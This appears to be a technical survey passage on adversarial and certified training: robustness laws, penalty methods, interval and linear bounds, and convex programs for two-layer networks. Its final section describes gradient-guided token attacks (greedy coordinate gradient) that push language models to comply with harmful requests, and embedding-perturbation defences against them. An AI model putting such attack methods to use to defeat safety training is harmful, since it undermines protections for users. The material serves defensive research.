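Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 that fitting data smoothly can take far more weights than fitting it at all. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the Euclidean length of the change in the input that causes it. If a function equals +1 or −1 at an example and has Lipschitz constant J, no perturbation shorter than 1/J can change its sign there. Their theorem covers noisy labels and models with p parameters of at most polynomial size. A model that fits n examples more closely than the noise level must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about

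$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

A network can fit n training examples with about n parameters, but if its Lipschitz constant must not grow with the input dimension d, it needs about nd. For CIFAR10, n is 50,000 and nd is about 154 million. With only 50,000 parameters, the Lipschitz constant would have to be at least about 55, up to a constant factor.

The theorem assumes isoperimetry, a property of Gaussian and similar distributions that makes every smooth function nearly constant on most inputs. Without this assumption, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough, according to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022). *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports an extension of the original law from squared loss to common classification losses, and a lower bound of order n^(1/d) for general bounded distributions. For CIFAR10, n^(1/d) is about 1.004, so this general bound is very weak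 in high dimension.

The law also concerns smoothness and training error, not accuracy on new images under attack. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) shows that about nd parameters, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to classify n training examples robustly if examples with different labels are more than four times the perturbation radius apart. The paper also proves that, for some data, robust accuracy on new inputs requires a network of size exponential in d, even though a linear classifier separates the two classes perfectly.

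The construction places points on a grid in the first d − 1 coordinates, with K positions along each, and gives every point an arbitrary label. The last coordinate is slightly above ½ for one label and slightly below ½ for the other, so an ordinary classifier needs only that coordinate. The adversary can move it to exactly ½ for every point, so a robust classifier has to encode the label of each grid position.

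The grid has K^(d−1) points, so there are 2^(K^(d−1)) ways to label it. A network with M parameters of b bits each can compute at most 2^(bM) different functions, so bM must be at least K^(d−1) to get every labelling right. Li and colleagues use a finer count that also covers real-valued weights and a small constant rate of error. With 15 positions per coordinate and 784 coordinates, the grid has about 10⁹²¹ points.

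The theorem also requires the data distribution to give every part of this grid a fair share of the probability. Photographs do not have arbitrary labels at 10⁹²¹ positions, and the theorem does not cover distributions that avoid most of the grid. Li and colleagues conjecture that the limited expressive power of practical networks, rather than the training algorithm, causes the low robust accuracy on test images. The theorem allows for this explanation but is weak evidence for it.

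They also consider data on a curved surface with only k dimensions inside the larger space. The network size must then be exponential in k, and a size roughly exponential in k is enough, apart from a factor of log d in the exponent. One study they cite compressed MNIST digits to about ten numbers each, which would make k far smaller than the 784 pixels in each image. But the result on sufficient size covers only perturbations that stay on the surface. PGD can produce perturbations that leave it, so the guarantee does not cover all the perturbations used in adversarial training.

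## Easier problems put in place of the hard ones

Researchers often replace the inner or outer problem with one that an algorithm can solve. The penalty method adds a penalty that grows with the distance the adversary moves the input, which can make the inner problem concave. Certified training lowers a computable upper bound on the worst-case loss. For networks with one hidden layer, a change of variables makes ordinary training convex and gives a convex upper bound on adversarial training. Language models need a different replacement because text cannot change by arbitrarily small amounts.

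### A price instead of a limit

Sinha and colleagues let the adversary move as far as it likes but subtract a cost that grows with the squared distance. For one example x with label y, the inner problem becomes

$$\varphi_\gamma(\theta)=\max_{\delta}\;\Big\{L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert^2\Big\}.$$

If the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes at a rate of at most L_xx, the second derivative of the loss along any straight line is at most L_xx. The second derivative of the penalty term is −γ, so that of the whole objective is at most L_xx − γ. When γ is larger than L_xx, this bound is negative and the objective is strongly concave. It then has a single maximum, and gradient ascent with a suitable step size closes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to it at every step.

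The earlier loss (θ − δ)² has curvature 2 in δ. If δ can be any real number and γ is above 2, the adversary's best choice is δ = −2θ/(γ − 2), which gives a penalized loss of γθ²/(γ − 2). With γ = 6, the adversary chooses δ = −0.25 when θ = 0.5, and the defender minimizes 1.5θ². The minimum is still at θ = 0, as it was with the hard limit |δ| ≤ 1, but it no longer has a kink. If γ is below 2, the loss grows faster than the penalty as |δ| increases, so the maximum is infinite.

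Because the worst perturbation is unique, Danskin's theorem gives the exact gradient of φ_γ. The smoothness bound given earlier, with an inner curvature of at least γ − L_xx, shows that this gradient changes at a rate of at most L_φ = L_θθ + L_θx²/(γ − L_xx), so the usual argument for non-convex minimization applies. Let F be the average of φ_γ over the data, let Δ be the difference between its starting value and its lowest value, and let σ² bound the variance of the stochastic gradients. If every attack comes within ν of its maximum, T steps of stochastic gradient descent satisfy

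$$\text{average of } \mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla F\rVert^2\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{\frac{8L_\varphi\Delta}{T}}+\frac{2L_{\theta x}^2\,\nu}{\gamma-L_{xx}}.$$

With σ = L_φ = 1 and Δ = 2, a million steps reduce the first term to 0.004. The second term shrinks only if the attacks become more accurate. The theorem guarantees an approximate stationary point of the penalized objective, which may not be its minimum.

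The argument fails for ReLU networks, whatever γ is. The slope of the loss |δ|, for example, jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, so L_xx is not finite. The penalized version |δ| − γδ²/2 has two equally high maxima, at 1/γ and −1/γ. A larger γ moves them closer together but never merges them. Sinha and colleagues therefore use exponential linear units, which return z for positive inputs and eᶻ − 1 for negative ones. Even with smooth units, γ must exceed L_xx, which is hard to calculate for a deep network. Second derivatives at the data points give an estimate. In their MNIST experiment, the penalized loss was strongly concave for 98% of the training images.

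The method covers only small perturbations. At the maximum, the slope of the loss equals the slope of the penalty, so the perturbation has length ‖∇ₓL‖/γ. If the slope of the loss never exceeds G, every perturbation is shorter than G/L_xx, because γ has to be larger than L_xx. In the example with γ = 6, the perturbation shrinks to zero as θ approaches 0, so training never includes δ = 1. A smaller γ allows longer perturbations, but once it drops below L_xx the method is a heuristic like PGD training. In the experiments of Sinha and colleagues, the method matched or beat others against imperceptible attacks and did worse against large ones.

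The penalized loss still gives a guarantee for a hard limit. A penalized adversary could choose any δ of length at most ε, so

$$L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\;\le\;\varphi_\gamma(\theta)+\frac{\gamma\varepsilon^2}{2}.$$

For θ = 0.5 and γ = 6, the right-hand side is 0.5625 at ε = 0.25, which is exactly the worst-case loss. At ε = 1 it is 3.375, while the worst-case loss is 2.25. The guarantee is exact at the distance the penalized adversary chooses and looser at others. Sinha and colleagues state it for distributions of data and limit how far the adversary may move examples on average, so it may move some farther than others. To cover new examples, they add a statistical error term, which they say may be too large for security-critical uses. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial methods.

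Awasthi and colleagues developed an attack on degree-2 polynomials that may exceed the perturbation limit by some factor. They also used a semidefinite program, a convex problem whose unknown is a matrix, to attack ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

### Intervals and straight lines

PGD training reduces a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Certified training reduces an upper bound, so a low enough training loss proves robustness.

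Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units, whose margin is

$$m(x)=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1)\;-\;v\,\max(0,\,x_1-x_2)\;+\;0.75, \qquad v=1.$$

The example is x = (1, 1) and ε = 0.5, so each input lies between 0.5 and 1.5. Interval bound propagation then works as follows:

1. The first unit receives a value between 0 and 2, and the second a value between −1 and 1.
2. After the ReLUs, the first unit's output lies between 0 and 2 and the second's between 0 and 1.
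3. The lowest margin combines the lowest first output with the highest second output, which gives 0 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25.

The method cannot certify this example, although the true lowest margin is 0.75. The first unit equals 0 only at the input (0.5, 0.5), and the second equals 1 only at (1.5, 0.5), so no single input produces both values.

A linear relaxation keeps track of the shared inputs. The first unit is always on, so it equals x₁ + x₂ − 1. The second is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, the straight line through the ends of its graph. Substituting both gives

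$$m(x)\;\ge\;0.5\,x_1+1.5\,x_2-0.75\;\ge\;0.25,$$

which certifies the example. In terms of the logistic loss, the true worst case is 0.387, the linear bound is 0.576 and the interval bound is 0.826.

Training can tighten a loose bound by changing the weights. For v between 0 and 1, the interval bound on the margin is 0.75 − v, while the true lowest margin stays at 0.75. Gradient descent on the interval loss therefore reduces v to 0, where the bound is exact. The network then loses whatever the second unit contributed on other inputs, even though the unit did not reduce the true lowest margin on this example. In this way, interval training can make a network easy to certify but lower its clean accuracy.

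### Relaxing one ReLU at a time

The relaxed linear program described earlier replaces the graph of each unstable ReLU with a triangle. This is the tightest convex relaxation of a single unit, but the resulting bound can still be loose. The earlier function f(δ) = max(0, δ) − 2 max(0, δ − 0.5) has a maximum of 0.5 for δ between −1 and 1, while straight lines gave an upper bound of 0.75. At δ = 0.5, the triangles allow outputs of 0.75 for the first ReLU and 0 for the second, so no method can prove a bound below 0.75 unless it considers both units together.

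Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that many fast verifiers solve a relaxation of this kind, exactly or approximately. They then computed the best bound such a relaxation can give for MNIST and CIFAR10 networks, which took more than 22 CPU-years. For both normally and robustly trained networks, this did little to close the gap between the existing bounds and what PGD found, so better choices of lines cannot close most of it.

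Complete verifiers get past the barrier by splitting units into on and off cases. Other methods relax several units jointly, but in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) consider these methods too computationally demanding for training.

### Tighter bounds can train worse networks

Training with intervals often gives higher certified accuracy than training with tighter bounds, even though tighter bounds are closer to the true worst-case loss. Jovanović and colleagues compared five relaxations on a small convolutional MNIST network with ε = 0.3. They measured tightness by taking a normally trained network, plotting the share of images that each relaxation certified at each ε, and computing the area under the curve.

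| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training with it |
|---|---|---|
| intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox (intervals at unstable ReLUs only) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) (CROWN at the last layer, intervals before it) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ (parallel lines around each ReLU) | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

hBox is provably tighter than intervals on every network, yet its result is lower. The lower result must come from the optimization. A tighter relaxation certifies every example that a looser one certifies, so the best weights for the looser relaxation would score at least as well under the tighter one. If training always found the best weights, the tighter relaxation could therefore never do worse.

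One of the two obstacles Jovanović and colleagues identify is that some bounds jump as the weights change. An example is the output max(0, x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is the only weight. For w between −1 and 1, the true minimum is 1. CROWN bounds an unstable ReLU from below by either 0 or its own input, whichever gives the smaller relaxation area. For w up to 0 it uses 0, and the bound is 1. For w just above 0 it uses the input x + w, and the bound drops to about 0. The slope just to the left of the jump is zero, so the gradient there does not show that the bound is about to drop.

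The other obstacle, which they call sensitivity, is that some bounds depend on the weights in a complicated way. Interval bounds are piecewise linear in the first layer's weights. DeepZ and CROWN multiply by slopes of the form u/(u − l), where l and u are bounds that also depend on the weights. Repeating this in every layer gives ratios of polynomials. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, the formula in the paper allows polynomials of degree up to 60,000. The actual bounds may be much simpler, but in one of their examples, gradient ascent on a DeepZ bound got stuck at a poor local maximum.

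The comparison fits this explanation. On a fully connected MNIST network, hBox reached 57.0% and intervals reached 74.0%, although hBox bounds are tighter and no more sensitive. DeepZ, whose bounds are continuous but sensitive, reached 64.2%. The one exception was a FashionMNIST network on which CROWN-IBP (R) beat intervals by 0.7 points. The five relaxations differ in several ways at once, so comparing them cannot show how much each obstacle contributes.

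A more controlled experiment widened the interval bounds before every ReLU by up to an amount ω. In one version the widening was constant, and in others it varied with the bounds and jumped at regular points. The versions with jumps were always tighter than the constant one. With ω = 1, constant widening gave 80.0% certified accuracy, one jump per unit of distance gave 81.8%, and 1,000 jumps per unit gave 57.0%. With ω = 0.01, the jumps made no difference. The experiment shows that training with a tighter bound can produce a worse network, but it does not isolate the jumps as the cause. Between jumps, the widened bounds have a slope of 1 + ωF with respect to the original ones, where F is the number of jumps per unit. For ω = 1 and F = 1,000, that multiplies gradients by 1,001 at every ReLU layer, which could disrupt training by itself.

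Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the tighter relaxations, for example by removing CROWN's switch between lower lines. Fixing one defect often introduced another, and none of the repaired versions outperformed plain intervals.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

Current methods train on a mixture of a PGD loss and an interval loss. The true worst-case loss lies between the two, but nobody knows where for a given network, so the mixture is not guaranteed to be an upper bound. Any guarantee comes from a complete verifier, which checks the network image by image after training.

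In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) replace the PGD loss with one based on the output of a second network. They first train a "teacher" adversarially. They then train a "student" with the same architecture to give each attacked image the probabilities that the teacher gives the clean version, while a small interval term keeps the bounds tight. The table compares both networks.

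| Dataset and ε | Teacher, clean | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, clean | Student, AutoAttack | Student, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47% | 98.97% | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% | 93.83% | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 33.16% | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

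The students' true robust accuracy is known to within 3.3 points, the largest gap between their certified accuracy and their accuracy under AutoAttack. The teachers' is known much less precisely, because the verifier α,β-CROWN could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Melis and colleagues record this as a certified accuracy of about 0, but if the ten images were a random sample, the result would still be compatible with a certified accuracy of up to about 26%. The loss of clean accuracy from certification is largest for CIFAR10 at ε = 8/255, where the student scores almost 20 points below the teacher.

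The weight of the interval term controls this trade-off. When Melis and colleagues reduced the weight on TinyImageNet, clean accuracy rose steadily. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply as the bounds became too loose for the verifier.

The student's advantage over other methods depends on the radius ε. On CIFAR10 at ε = 2/255, training with plain intervals gives a certified accuracy of 55.99%, about 9 points below the student's. At 8/255 it gives 35.28%, only about half a point below the student's, though with 5 points lower clean accuracy. SortNet, a specialized architecture whose output cannot change faster than its input, does better than the student at 8/255, with 40.39% certified and 54.84% clean accuracy, but worse at 2/255.

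Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, question comparisons that use a single setting for each method. They searched for the settings that gave the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy, with 300 training runs per method and benchmark. Older methods improved considerably with this tuning. On CIFAR10 at ε = 8/255, all four main methods they tested, including plain intervals, contributed to the set of best combinations, and the differences between methods were small. They conclude that progress at this radius has stalled.

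Kaulen and colleagues also found that tuning on the test set, which they describe as common practice, inflates the results. When they tuned on held-out training images instead, every method did worse on the test set. The held-out images were 20% of the training set, so if the networks did not train on them, the smaller training set may account for part of the drop. Most of the results that Melis and colleagues use for comparison come from a benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues name as an example of this practice, so an improvement of half a point is hard to interpret.

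### An exact convex form for one hidden layer

Bounds and penalties change the inner problem, while the convex program for ReLU networks with one hidden layer changes the outer one. Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks*, start from a result of Pilanci and Ergen about ordinary training. The network computes a sum of terms α max(0, u·x), and the training objective is any convex loss plus (β/2)(‖u‖² + α²) for every unit. The reformulation has four steps:

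1. Each unit is on for some of the n training examples and off for the rest. List all the on-off patterns that some u can produce.
2. Once a unit's pattern is fixed, its outputs on the training examples depend only on the product |α|u. Call this vector v if α is positive and w if it is negative.
3. Among all ways to split a given v into α and u, the smallest value of (‖u‖² + α²)/2 is ‖v‖. The penalty therefore becomes β‖v‖.
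4. Two units with the same pattern and the same sign of α can merge. The sum of their vectors has the same pattern, and by the triangle inequality its penalty is no higher.

One v and one w per pattern are therefore enough. The new problem minimizes a convex function of these vectors, under linear inequalities that make each vector produce its own pattern. It has the same optimal value as the original if the network is wide enough, and n + 1 units always suffice.

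The problem is now hard because of its size. If the n training inputs span r dimensions, there can be up to 2r(e(n − 1)/r)ʳ patterns, where e is about 2.718. For forty points in the plane, the limit is 11,239. For the 11,809 MNIST images of twos and eights, it would be about 10¹²⁶⁷ if the images spanned all 784 dimensions. The exact method is polynomial in the number of examples but exponential in r.

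Bai and colleagues therefore sample patterns at random. They prove that after enough samples, a number proportional to n and independent of r, one more random pattern is unlikely to lower the optimal loss. As they acknowledge, this does not bound the distance from the true optimum, because a rarely sampled pattern might lower the loss greatly. The guarantee can also be weak. For the forty points, the loss stopped improving noticeably at 128 patterns, where the theorem guarantees only that, with a probability of at least 44%, the chance of a further improvement is at most 56%.

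The experiment on the twos and eights used 24 patterns and compared three methods with squared loss. Ordinary gradient training reached 98.86% test accuracy in 74 seconds. The paper's own solver, stopped after ten iterations, reached 98.90% in 802 seconds with about half the training loss. A general-purpose convex solver took more than four hours and brought the training loss down from the hundreds to 1.1, but its test accuracy was only 70.99%. With cross-entropy loss, the same solver reached 98.21%, still slightly below gradient training. So a global optimum of the training problem does not necessarily give a better classifier.

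### The robust convex program

With an adversary, a unit's pattern can change when the inputs change, and the reformulation is then no longer valid. Bai and colleagues prevent this with stricter inequalities. For every training example x_k and every vector v in the program, they require

$$s_k\,(x_k\cdot v)\;\ge\;\varepsilon\lVert v\rVert_1,$$

where s_k is 1 if the unit should be on for that example and −1 if it should be off. The largest change that an ℓ∞ perturbation can make to x_k·v is ε‖v‖₁, so every unit keeps its state throughout the perturbation set of every training example. In the language of verifiers, the program allows no unstable ReLUs on the training data.

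The network is then affine around each training example. If g_k is its slope there, the worst-case hinge loss is

$$\max\big(0,\;1-y_k f(x_k)+\varepsilon\lVert g_k\rVert_1\big),$$

the same formula as for a linear classifier. The slope g_k is a sum of the vectors v and w that are active at x_k, so the whole problem is convex and has no inner maximization left. Similar formulas exist for squared loss and binary cross-entropy. The solution gives a network whose worst-case training objective is guaranteed to be no higher than the value of the program. This remains true with sampled patterns, since leaving out a pattern only removes possible networks.

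Unlike the program for ordinary training, however, the robust one gives only an upper bound on the best achievable value, and the bound can be poor. Suppose one negative example lies at the centre of a square with corners (±1, ±1), and 20 positive examples lie along its edges at intervals of 0.4. With ε = 0.25, the perturbation sets of the positive examples overlap and cover the whole boundary of the square, so any line through the interior cuts through one of them. Hidden units in the program cannot switch within a perturbation set, so none can switch inside the square, and the network has to be affine there. If it gives all four corners a positive score, the score at the centre is also positive, because it is their average. The program therefore cannot classify all the examples correctly. A wide network with one hidden layer could do so robustly if its units were allowed to switch within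 the perturbation sets, because the centre's set is 0.5 away from the others and such networks can approximate any continuous function.

The number of patterns can also increase, to 2ⁿ in the worst case, because the list has to include those that occur only after a perturbation. Bai and colleagues illustrated the robust program on 34 random points in the plane, using up to 360 patterns, and the resulting boundary fitted the boxes around the points. They discuss extensions to other architectures, but their analysis is for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, which are much simpler than those that usually need adversarial training.

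### Perturbing embeddings instead of text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. An adversary can add or replace tokens, for example to make the model comply with a harmful request. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to add 20 of them. No token lies a small step away from another, so PGD cannot search the set directly.

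Attacks on text can still use gradients to find promising token substitutions, but they then have to test them on the model. Greedy coordinate gradient, a common attack, normally tests 512 candidates in each of 500 rounds, or 256,000 model evaluations for a single request. Adversarial training would have to repeat such a search for every example in every batch.

The model's first layer replaces each token with a vector, its embedding, and the later layers are differentiable functions of these vectors. Many recent training methods therefore perturb the embeddings instead of the text. A ten-step PGD attack then needs only ten gradient computations. This saves computation, but the inner maximization problem is still non-concave, so the attack is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation.

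How well robustness to embedding perturbations approximates robustness to word substitutions depends partly on the size of the perturbation. Suppose that "good" has the embedding (1, 0), "great" has (0.8, 0.6) and "bad" has (0.9, −0.5). The distance from "good" to "great" is 0.63, and the distance to "bad" is 0.51. A ball of radius 0.1 around "good" contains neither of the other words, so a model could be robust everywhere in it and still fail when "great" replaces "good". A ball large enough to contain "great" also contains "bad", and a model that treats all three words alike cannot distinguish "good" from "bad". Most points in either ball correspond to no text.

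Whether training on perturbed embeddings protects against changes to text is an empirical question. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) found that models trained only on perturbed embeddings also became considerably more resistant to attacks that change the text.

The protection is incomplete. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) tested defended models with several attacks and counted a request as broken if any of them succeeded. By this measure, earlier defences, including ones trained on embeddings, failed on more than 50% of requests. Training that combined text attacks with embedding perturbations reduced this figure to below 20%, using a similar amount of computation to training on embeddings alone. As with images, a stronger attack might break more of the remaining requests.
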